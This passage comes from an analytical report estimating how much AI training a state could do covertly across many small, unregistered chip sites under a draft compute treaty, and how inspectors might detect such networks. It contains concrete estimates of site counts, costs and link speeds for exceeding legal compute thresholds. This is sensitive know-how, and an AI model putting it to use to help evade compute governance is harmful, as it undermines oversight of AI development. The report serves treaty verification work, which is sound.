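Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and the answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If eight replicas need only 1.26 times the compute of standard training, as measured at 2.4 billion parameters, the same method gives a multiple of about 3 at 10,000 sites. Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which error is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116 for N parameters and M replicas. Converted to compute, this formula gives a multiple of about 1.6 at eight replicas and nearly 9 at 10,000.

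The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Charles and colleagues fitted four formulas to their smaller runs, then tested them on their 2.4-billion-parameter runs. A power law in the number of replicas, the kind of formula behind Epoch AI's rule, made the worst predictions. The best formula put the number of replicas in the exponent, which makes the penalty grow much faster at high replica counts. But it too is based on runs with at most eight replicas, so it is not reliable for thousands.

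### Rahman's efficiency factors

Rahman built a fuller model for a state that hides its sites. He multiplies the compute of the run by an efficiency factor η, itself a product of up to four factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

η_H covers the gap between exchanges and equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H). The coefficient α falls as models grow and is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters, so H = 50 gives 0.91. At small scale the penalty is much steeper. For the formula to reproduce the tests by Horoi and colleagues with 178 million parameters, α would have to be about 0.25.

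η_comp is the 1 per cent penalty for compression, or 0.99, which Rahman bases on the Covenant-72B run. *DiLoCoX* is less reassuring. In that paper's tests on a 107-billion-parameter model, *DiLoCoX* reached an error of 4.20 with all its techniques, 4.02 without compression and 3.90 with standard synchronisation. Compression accounted for more than half of the gap. But errors around 4 mean that the models had barely begun to learn, and the gap could have narrowed later in training.

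η_rep covers the divergence of the replicas. Rahman compares it to two hikers who descend parallel valleys, so that the point midway between them lies on the hill. He takes the effect from the Google study, assumes that it weakens as models grow, and gets values between 0.15 and 0.90. It is the largest loss in most of his simulated runs.

η_act applies only when several sites split one copy of the model and compress the activations they send each other. His conservative setting for a pipeline of eight stages gives 0.56, which is about 8 per cent lost at each of the seven boundaries. The subspace method described earlier lost nothing measurable in its own, much smaller tests.

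The next table compares his results for sites under the draft treaty's limit with Epoch AI's rule. The runs with 7, 34 and 101 sites train a model with 160 billion parameters, and the run with 625 sites trains one with 250 billion. All runs use H = 19, and each site has its own full copy of the model, so η_act is 1.

| Sites | Efficiency factor, Rahman | Efficiency factor, Epoch AI's rule | Rahman's extra factor for overtraining |
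|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 34 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 101 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 625 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Rahman estimates a greater loss than Epoch AI's rule does, and the gap grows with the number of sites. At 625 sites he expects a spread-out run to need about 6.6 times the compute of a central one, while the rule gives 3.5 times. Epoch AI's rule covers only the number of replicas, whereas Rahman also includes factors for interval and compression. Together these come to about 0.93, which explains roughly half the gap at 7 sites but little of it at 625. The rest comes from his steeper penalty for adding sites: each doubling requires about 23 per cent more compute, compared with 14 per cent under Epoch AI's rule.

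His penalty also seems high compared with the measurements. Google's eight replicas had an efficiency factor of about 0.8 on a model with 2.4 billion parameters. He estimates 0.60 for seven sites training a model nearly 70 times larger, even though the sites exchange data more often and he assumes that larger models lose less efficiency. He says that his extrapolations are typically pessimistic, and the increasing amount of compute lost per percentage point of error could account for some of the difference.

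The published formula doesn't fully account for his numbers either. With 34 sites, raising H from 19 local steps to 20 lowers total efficiency from 0.370 to 0.364, more than ten times the drop due to η_H. For a 91-billion-parameter model, efficiency is 0.82 with 16 sites and H = 2, but 0.80 with two sites and H = 18. The replica factor must therefore also depend heavily on H. This makes sense because replicas that exchange often have no time to drift apart, but it means that his results depend more on link speed than the formula suggests.

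The last column of the table covers a separate problem, overtraining. Memory limits the size of model a site can hold, so a large network trains a small model on too much text. At 101 sites, the 160-billion-parameter model gets 21 times the efficient number of tokens, and a central developer could match its quality with about 37 per cent of the compute by training a larger model. With 34 sites, both factors together leave 0.37 × 0.63, or about 23 per cent. Rahman himself thinks the overtraining factor is too severe when the excess is modest, because developers often overtrain on purpose to get a model that is cheaper to run.

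### What happens beyond 16 replicas

Rahman fitted his main factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. He then applied them to up to 250 times more replicas and to models 10 to 300 times larger. The few tests with more replicas suggest that neither his curve nor Epoch AI's is reliable.

Horoi and colleagues tested DiLoCo with up to 128 replicas, using a fixed amount of text and compute. On the 178-million-parameter model, its error was 2.4 per cent above standard training's with eight replicas, 10.9 per cent with 64 and 16.5 per cent with 128. The gap was smaller for the 512-million-parameter model, at 1.6 per cent with eight replicas and 8.7 per cent with 64. Even 8.7 per cent represents a very large loss of compute. With 64 replicas, the larger model's error was barely lower than that of the smaller model trained the standard way (2.863 against 2.881), and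 training the smaller model takes about an eighth of the compute.

The compute multiples for the 512-million-parameter model come from interpolating between the team's two standard runs. IsoLoCo is the improved method that Horoi and colleagues propose.

| Replicas | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo | Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4× | 0.8× | 1.5× |
| 16 | 1.9× | 1.0× | 1.7× |
| 32 | 3.2× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
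| 64 | 7.1× | 2.1× | 2.3× |

For ordinary DiLoCo, the rule works up to about 16 replicas and then fails badly. Going from 8 to 16 replicas takes about 30 per cent more compute, and going from 32 to 64 more than doubles the compute needed. A network of a hundred sites is in the range where compute rises steeply with each added replica.

The penalty for a real network would probably be smaller. With 64 replicas, each replica in this test processed only about 32,000 tokens per step, compared with 393,000 for each Covenant participant. A covert run would also train a model hundreds of times larger, and every comparison of model sizes shows a smaller penalty for larger models when there are many replicas. How much smaller it would be at 160 billion parameters is unknown.

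For models above roughly half a billion parameters, the controlled comparisons stop at 16 replicas. The Google study stopped at eight for 2.4 billion parameters and four for 10 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that Google's later design reached parity with eight learners at up to 9 billion parameters, but it compares test scores, which may not reveal a loss of 20 or 30 per cent of the compute. Covenant-72B used up to 20 participants, but there is no centrally trained equivalent to compare it with. The original DiLoCo tests went up to 64 replicas, but each extra replica added its own compute, so they measured whether more chips helped, not how efficiently the chips were used.

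### Better ways of averaging

A state that cared about efficiency could use a newer method than DiLoCo, which dates from 2023. Horoi and colleagues noticed that DiLoCo resembles model merging, in which developers combine several separately fine-tuned copies of a model into one. Merged models interfere with one another more as their number grows, and so do DiLoCo's replicas. The team therefore tried five merging methods in place of plain averaging, leaving out the outer momentum to isolate each one's effect. Two methods that drop part of each update didn't help, and a third was clearly worse than averaging. Two that rebalance the averaged update did better, and the team built IsoLoCo on the stronger of these, which also needed less compute.

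Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of directions, each with its own strength. In an averaged outer gradient, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. IsoLoCo gives every direction the average strength and then applies the usual Nesterov momentum. With eight replicas, cutting the strong directions down to the average without raising the weak ones gave an error of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for the full method and 2.950 for DiLoCo. The gain therefore comes mostly from stopping a few directions from dominating the update. Computing the strengths exactly is slow, but an approximation cut total training time by about 15 per cent and raised the error by about 0.45 per cent.

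At 64 replicas, IsoLoCo cut the compute multiple for the 512-million-parameter model from about 7 to about 2. But a central cluster could also use IsoLoCo, with one replica, and against that baseline the multiple is about 3. Combining IsoLoCo with Muon inside each replica gave slightly better results at 32 or more replicas. Rahman's simulator doesn't include improvements like these, so its penalties for large numbers of sites could be too high even if they are right for ordinary DiLoCo.

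IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo narrows with model size, from 2.4 per cent lower error at 512 million parameters to 1.2 per cent at 1 billion, the largest model the team trained. The team also hasn't tested IsoLoCo with the strong compression that sites on 100 Mbps lines would need. Such compression keeps only a few large entries of each update, and the result may have a very different balance of directions from the full update.

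## How much training could a given number of hidden chips deliver?

The efficiency factor is the last number needed to turn a count of hidden chips into an amount of training. The conversion is

equivalent compute = sites × peak speed per site × seconds × utilisation × efficiency factor

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. The result is the compute a single well-connected cluster would need to train a model of the same size equally well.

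One of Rahman's simulated networks has 34 sites, each within the draft treaty's cluster limit, connected by 100 Mbps lines, and runs for 740 days. He treats that as the longest useful run, because anything longer would be overtaken by a run that started later with better hardware and software. Each site can perform 31.68 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

| Quantity | Multiply by | Result |
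|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one site | – | 3.17 × 10^16 FLOP per second |
| Peak speed of all sites | 34 | 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Most the chips could do in 740 days | 6.39 × 10^7 seconds | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Operations performed | 0.40 (utilisation) | 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Equivalent compute | 0.37 (efficiency factor) | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Adjusted for the model's size | 0.625 | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

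The same 544 chips in one building would deliver the full 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP. They could also hold a model of the right size, so the last correction, for model size, would not apply. Splitting them across 34 sites therefore loses about three-quarters of the training they could deliver.

At 40 per cent utilisation, one such site would stay just under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but two together would exceed it.

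### Is 40 per cent utilisation realistic?

Rahman's results imply the 40 per cent figure, which looks optimistic for small sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, notable training runs have achieved between 17 and 55 per cent, with GPT-4 at around 34.

The runs over slow links did worse on this measure. INTELLECT-1 reached 36 to 41 per cent, but its token counts suggest Prime Intellect calculated that figure against 16-bit speed. Against 8-bit speed, it would be about 20 per cent. Each Covenant-72B participant averaged about 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly 12 per cent of the 8-bit speed of the minimum hardware. Participants who finished early waited for the others, so their chips could probably have done more.

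The 34 sites would deliver an equivalent compute of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, 5.1 × 10^24 at 20 per cent and 3.1 × 10^24 at 12 per cent. Even the lowest figure is three times the treaty's ban threshold, but none reaches 10^25.

### Models that are too small for their compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Hoffmann described a model's error as a fixed floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as it sees more text. When one term is much larger than the other, using more of the budget to reduce it lowers the total error. They found that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, which developers call the Chinchilla rule after a model the team trained. A model trained on much more text than this is overtrained.

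Under this rule, compute equals 120 × N² for a model with N parameters. The 34 sites perform 2.75 × 10^25 operations, so the best model for them would have about 480 billion parameters and train on 9.6 trillion tokens. But each site has to hold a full copy of the model, and in Rahman's simulation each has memory for only 160 billion parameters. With the same compute, the smaller model trains on about 29 trillion tokens, or 180 per parameter. Rahman counts this as seven times too much, which implies an optimum of about 26 tokens per parameter rather than 20.

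The extra text helps less and less because it can't reduce the error caused by the model's small size. A central developer could get the same quality by training a larger model with 62.5 per cent of the compute. At 51 times the efficient amount of text, the worst case in the simulation, a central developer could do so with 21 per cent.

Adding sites doesn't allow a larger model, since each new site holds another copy of the same small one. Going from 34 sites to 101 triples the hardware but raises the adjusted compute by only about a fifth, from 6.4 × 10^24 to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

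The adjustment may be too harsh, since a state that meant to run its model on hidden chips would, like other developers, want a smaller one that takes less compute to run. Epoch AI notes that recent open models have been trained on up to 480 tokens per active parameter. However, that comparison makes the small sites look better than they should, because it counts only the parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter.

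The underlying formula is also uncertain at this scale. Hoffmann's team fitted it to models with up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, and Rahman warns that its error beyond that range could go in either direction.

### From two sites to 4,706

Rahman searched for the cheapest network that would reach each of seven targets, some of which are legal thresholds and others the estimated compute of well-known models. The number of operations performed is his equivalent compute divided by his efficiency factor.

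| Target | Sites | H100-equivalents | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Equivalent compute | Adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 | $6.3 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $30.7 million | 2.75 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 | $91.3 million | 8.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
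| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 9,850 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 46,080 | $2.32 billion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,300 | $3.80 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The cost estimates are about twice the price of the chips, to cover servers and networking. They leave out electricity, buildings and staff, which probably matter more for a hundred small rooms than for one data centre.

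Rahman concludes that an evader could exceed the thresholds in the draft treaty, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 with $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion of hardware respectively. These figures are too high if regulators count operations performed, as SB 53, whose threshold is 10^26, appears to do. At 40 per cent utilisation, 13 sites would perform 10^25 operations in 740 days, and 124 sites, costing a little over $100 million, would perform 10^26 in the same time. The resulting model would be no better than one a central developer could train with fewer than 10^25 operations. A network can therefore exceed a compute limit long before it produces a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent.

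The memory limit that MIRI has since proposed, 1,280 GB per unregistered cluster, mainly affects the middle of the table. Rahman estimates that it would cut the largest model a site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50 per cent more. MIRI's own summary gives nearly double the cost. The networks of 2, 2,880 and 4,706 sites already use sixteen H100s per site, which have exactly 1,280 GB, so the limit would not affect them. A state could still pass 10^24 FLOP with two sites and $1.6 million.

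### Idle chips in the largest networks

The two largest networks in the table use their chips very inefficiently. The network of 4,706 sites has 75,300 H100s, which could perform 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 740 days at peak 8-bit speed. They perform 2.5 × 10^26, or about 2.7 per cent of that. In a single cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, the same chips would deliver 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 38 times the network's equivalent compute and about 180 times its adjusted compute. Even at 30 per cent utilisation, the cluster would deliver well over 10^27 FLOP.

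The most likely cause is the link between sites. In these two networks, each pair of sites shares one copy of a 180-billion-parameter model, so they send activations back and forth for every token. At 2.7 per cent utilisation, a pair processes about 1,600 tokens a second, and a 100 Mbps line can carry about 64,000 bits for each. A model as wide as GPT-3 produces about 197,000 bits of activations per token, so the line would be full if the activations were compressed roughly threefold.

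The 100-fold compression that Ramasinghe and colleagues tested on much smaller models might remove most of the waiting. But giving the same 180-billion-parameter model fifteen times more training would mostly overtrain it. To benefit, the state would have to spread each copy of a much larger model over many more sites, and nobody has trained a model that way at close to this size.

The simulation's figure of 4,706 sites is also a doubtful estimate of the minimum. Going from 625 to 2,880 sites raises the equivalent compute by a factor of only 1.7. Between 34 and 101 sites, tripling the number roughly doubles the compute, and if that trend continued, about a thousand sites would reach 10^26. However, those sites would all hold the same small model, so their adjusted compute would probably be little better than that of 101 sites.

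### Would the result match frontier models?

Rahman's adjusted figures don't support his claim that distributed training under these limits can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The network that matches GPT-5 in equivalent compute has an adjusted compute of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the 6.6 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The largest network reaches 2.1 × 10^25, the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

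Epoch AI lists Grok 4, not GPT-5, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times the equivalent compute of the 4,706-site network and 24 times its adjusted compute. The earlier estimate of what a developer could train by late 2026, about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, is more than 100 times the network's adjusted compute.

Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs each month, or one every day and a half. The 4,706 hidden sites together would take two years to do the equivalent of one run.

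The network would still produce a much better model than GPT-4, because developers have learned to get more from the same compute. If the threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite held from 2023 to 2026, the 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP from 101 sites would achieve as much as about 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have with early-2023 methods. That assumes the state has access to the best current methods.

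Under a treaty that capped new training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a run across 34 hidden sites would use more than six times the compute of the largest legal run. The resulting model might still be worse than models trained before the treaty began.

### How small a share of the world's chips this is

All these networks would use a small fraction of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. The 34 sites would use 0.0035 per cent of that stock and the 4,706 sites about 0.5 per cent. One per cent of the stock is 157,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the largest simulated network needs.

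The share is larger when measured against a single country's chips. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, which excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. The 34 sites would use 0.05 per cent of that total and the 4,706 sites about 6.5 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at that time. That is at least twenty times as much as the largest simulated network would use.

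New chips are also arriving quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Three and a half days of those shipments would equal the 75,300 H100s. However, Epoch AI reports that five large American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government bound by a treaty could start by counting their chips. A covert programme would more likely draw on the remaining 4.6 million or so, or on chips that its own government controls.

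### Faster and slower links

Rahman also calculated the cheapest network that would reach 10^25 FLOP of equivalent compute at different link speeds. The national averages are internet speeds for April 2026, which were 207 Mbps download and 47 Mbps upload in China, and 310 Mbps download and 57 Mbps upload in the United States.

| Link speed | Sites | Hardware cost | Steps between exchanges (H) | Efficiency factor | Adjusted compute |
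|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million | 61 | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Chinese average | 38 | $34.3 million | 25 | 0.33 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| US average | 34 | $30.7 million | 20 | 0.36 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million | 19 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $18.6 million | 7 | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 1 Gbps | 16 | $12.9 million | 2 | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10^24 |

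A central cluster would need about 200 H100s for the same compute and would cost roughly $10 million. The hidden network costs about three times as much as that cluster with 100 Mbps links between sites, and about 30 per cent more with 1 Gbps links. A faster link lets the sites exchange updates more often, so their copies of the model drift apart less. Delay between sites makes no significant difference.

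The hardware the state needs rises steeply below 100 Mbps, to nearly four times as much at 30 Mbps and about 90 times as much at 10 Mbps. In the 10 Mbps network, as in the two largest networks in the earlier table, pairs of sites share a copy of the model. Its chips do useful work less than half a per cent of the time. It has the highest adjusted compute in this table because two sites together can hold a model with 310 billion parameters, which needs far less overtraining.

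These results probably overstate how well networks on 100 Mbps lines would perform, because the simulation appears to leave out the growth in each site's downloads as sites are added. An exchange among 34 sites takes under three minutes in the simulation, compared with the 27 minutes estimated earlier for a network with a central server. If the earlier estimate is right, a 100 Mbps line would perform more like a 10 Mbps line in the simulation, although a state could buy faster downloads.

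### Shorter runs

A network that runs for six months instead of 740 days performs about a quarter as many operations. In that time, the 34 sites would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of equivalent compute. The adjusted figure falls proportionally less, from 6.4 × 10^24 to about 2.4 × 10^24, because a shorter run overtrains the model less.

Rahman's claim that the networks exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even over six months is true only for networks of 34 sites or more, measured against the draft treaty's 10^24 limit. In that time, seven sites would reach about 8 × 10^23, and the 4,706 sites would reach 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the 10^26 they were chosen to reach.

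A state could train faster by adding sites, but the efficiency factor falls as the network grows. On Rahman's curve, reaching 10^25 FLOP in six months instead of 740 days would take around 250 sites, more than seven times as many. Two sites would need most of the 740 days to pass 10^24 FLOP. The state therefore has to choose between many sites for a short time and fewer sites for longer, and each option gives other countries a different kind of chance to detect the training.

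### Assumptions that favour the evader

Rahman names three assumptions in his simulation that make the state's task easier than it would be in practice. He assumes that the state can train for two years, that every site finishes its work at the same moment, and that the state never runs out of fresh text.

The assumption about text becomes unrealistic quickly. He writes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have managed to collect from the open web. His table implies a good deal more than that:

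| Sites | Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 160 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| 34 | 160 billion | 29 trillion |
| 101 | 160 billion | 85 trillion |
| 625 | 250 billion | 166 trillion |
| 4,706 | 180 billion | 235 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and, according to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth trained on more than 30 trillion. A state with 34 sites would need about as much text as Behemoth. With more sites, it would have to repeat text or generate it with other models, and a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. Rahman expects this to reduce quality moderately. It would matter most for the networks that are already badly overtrained, so the adjusted compute for 101 sites or more is probably an overestimate.

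Sites that finish at different times cause a smaller efficiency loss because Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't make faster sites wait for slower ones, at least with the 16 or fewer learners that Google tested.

Other assumptions make the state's task look harder. Rahman assumes a larger efficiency loss from adding sites than Epoch AI does, and he leaves out newer averaging methods such as IsoLoCo. Using the efficiency factor of 0.50 that Epoch AI's rule gives for 34 sites would raise the equivalent compute to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting utilisation to 20 per cent would more than cancel that increase.

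### Fewer and larger sites

The small sites cause most of these losses. They have too little memory for a large model, they provide substantial compute only when many replicas are combined, and they use ordinary internet lines. A state that accepted larger sites and connected them with its own fibre would avoid nearly all of the losses.

Epoch AI studied an extreme case, in which a company trains one model across 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Each would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and together they would draw 10 GW. They would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation.

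This network uses standard data-parallel training, so its copies of the model stay identical, but the training speed depends on how quickly they can exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of about 1.1 billion. That gives 1.8 million steps of a little under five seconds each. For the run to take no more than 5 per cent longer, each exchange must finish within a quarter of a second.

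A ring of 4,800 km of fibre delays the signal by 24 milliseconds. The gradients come to about 1.1 petabits at 16 bits per number, so sending them at 6 petabits per second takes another 190 milliseconds. A link that fast has 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

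The resulting efficiency factor is at least 0.95, compared with 0.37 for Rahman's 34 sites. Epoch AI also considered a network of more than a thousand small data centres and saw minimal benefits, "except perhaps for concealing them".

A state training a model covertly wouldn't need anything on this scale. Suppose it had ten sites with 1,000 H100s each. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 740 days, about as many as were used to train Grok 4. The best model size for that compute is about 2 trillion parameters, and each site would have 80 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model. With batches of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek used, each step would take about 98 seconds. Exchanging full gradients in 5 per cent of that time would require about 7 terabits per second. By Epoch AI's figures, a single pair of fibres carries about 51 terabits per second.

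If the state had only ordinary links of a few gigabits per second, it could use DiLoCo instead. Epoch AI's rule gives an efficiency factor of about 0.64 for ten replicas, so the network would deliver 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 15 times the adjusted compute of the 4,706 small sites, with less than a seventh of the chips. Covenant-72B used a method of this kind with up to 20 participants, but its model was nearly 30 times smaller.

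Each of these ten sites would hold more than sixty times as many chips as the draft treaty allows without registration. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find sites of this size.

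## Would a network of small sites stay hidden?

Splitting a training run across many sites makes each site smaller but takes more chips in total. In one of Rahman's simulated networks, 34 sites use 544 H100-equivalents for training that about 200 could do in one building. A state that wanted to train a banned model in secret would first need chips that other countries had not counted, so those countries could look for the missing chips as well as for the sites. Small sites give off few physical signs, so a search would depend mostly on chip records and on people willing to talk. Both help less against a government than against a company.

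### Missing chips

Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how developers can use their chips but don't reduce the compute they need. They therefore expect export controls to stay useful. Rahman adds that the inefficiency of a spread-out run helps inspectors, because the evader has to get more hardware past them.

A chip register would have to be nearly complete, though. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence services and police would search for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers. MIRI expects them to find a very large percentage, so few could be set aside. But even a small remainder could be enough for a covert network. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a search found 99 per cent of them, the remaining 11,600 would equip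 21 networks of 34 sites. If it found 99.9 per cent, the rest would still equip two.

Scher and colleagues accept that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so they reject plans that track only newly made chips. They don't trust voluntary declarations either, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments recognise what is at stake.

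Exemptions for small users complicate the count. The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers exempting small users when inspectors trace where chips go. Such exemptions spare hobbyists and university laboratories, but a network of small sites looks on paper like a collection of exempt users. The paper therefore defines a cluster to include all the chips that one organisation controls, however widely it scatters them. Inspectors would still have to show that one organisation controls the chips.

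A state with its own chip factories is harder still to check, because its chips might never appear in a foreign supplier's records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the case for registers on how few companies make advanced chips, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, followed by Samsung and Intel. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. Other countries would therefore have to watch factories as well as chips. Ansari considers doing so partly possible today.

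### Power, heat and traffic

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a site with 16 of the chips draws up to about 20 kilowatts before cooling. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with about 80,000 households, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, the site uses as much electricity as 16 homes, or about one home per chip. The table lists the power draw of larger sites alongside Scher and colleagues' earlier judgements of whether anyone could find them.

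| H100s at one site | Maximum draw | Equivalent in households | Could other countries find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 16 | Probably quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 10,000 | Probably |
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 100,000 | Yes, hard to hide |

Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres. Rahman writes that nobody could detect a site below the monitoring threshold by its heat or electricity use. That is plausible for satellites, but less certain for the local electricity company, which meters every customer and would record a steady load day and night for two years. But according to Ansari, nobody can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing by power readings alone, and no published study measures how often such detection raises false alarms. Foreign inspectors would also need access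 to the meters, which a cheating government could refuse.

Splitting a run may give a state less secrecy than expected. The 34 sites would together draw nearly 700 kilowatts, while a single cluster of 200 H100s that could do the same training would draw about 255. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could find a site five times as large as that cluster. At this scale, the main benefit of splitting is that each site stays under the registration threshold, so finding one doesn't prove a violation. Splitting hides much more in the largest simulated network, whose 4,706 sites would together draw about 96 megawatts.

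Data traffic is an equally poor clue. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an investigator can see how much a site sends and where, but not what. Rahman calculates that each site in a network exceeding 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 Mbps, and notes that the average American home connection has more capacity than that. But a site running at 40 Mbps around the clock would move about 13 terabytes a month, which is a lot for a home to use. The real figure may be higher, because the simulation appears to leave out the growth in downloads as sites are added. Still, a provider that searched for heavy users would find many innocent ones.

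### How one site could expose the rest

The more sites a network has, the more likely it is that at least one will be discovered. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of being discovered, whether through a neighbour, an electrician or a routine inspection, and that these chances are independent. The next table shows the chance that at least one site is discovered during a 740-day run, at this risk and at a tenth of it. Both risks are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

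| Sites | Risk of 1% per site per year | Risk of 0.1% per site per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 34 | 50% | 7% |
| 101 | 87% | 19% |
| 625 | Over 99% | 72% |
| 4,706 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The risk of discovery, whatever its true level, grows quickly with the number of sites. Two sites would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's 10^24 limit and could stay hidden with ordinary luck, but a network of thousands would need almost perfect secrecy.

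The length of the run also affects the risk of discovery. Rahman thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence work are more effective against long operations, which favours a shorter run. But finishing a 10^25 run in six months takes about 250 sites, or 125 site-years of exposure, while a two-year run takes 34 sites, or 69 site-years. The short run is riskier if leaks come mainly from the sites, and the long run is riskier if they come mainly from a few planners at headquarters who know everything.

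How much an inspector could prove from one site is disputed. Rahman writes that finding a single site can yield evidence that exposes the whole operation, but also that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site was part of one. The contents of the site's machines could settle the question, if the inspector could read them. Each site holds the whole model unless several sites split a copy between them. Training a 160-billion-parameter model on an efficient amount of text takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but 16 H100s could perform only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years at 40 per cent utilisation. An unpublished, well-trained model of that size on a 16-chip site would therefore be good evidence that other sites had helped to train it.

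Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors escalate in steps if the evidence is unclear. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate one part of the programme more closely, demand that a cluster pause, or impose partial penalties. Baker and colleagues also note that in nuclear agreements, others may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. This helps most against a state, which can turn inspectors away but not without drawing attention.

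Exposing one site may not end the run, however, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let training continue when sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

### Purchases and staff

Buying the chips also leaves financial records. Rahman estimates that the 625-site network would need $441 million of hardware and argues that investigators could easily detect private purchases that large in a market economy. Auditors could adapt the methods banks use to catch customers who split one large payment into many small ones. Ansari reports that researchers have used customs data to trace semiconductors that reach a restricted buyer through third countries. Both methods can work against a state that has to import its chips, but they reveal little about chips a state already owns. The $31 million for 34 sites would also be a tiny part of a large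 military budget.

Staff are probably the best source of leads. Someone has to install and repair the equipment at every site, and Rahman expects a spread-out network to need a much larger workforce than one cluster with the same chips. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited with several well-known models, excluding most data-centre staff:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
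|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

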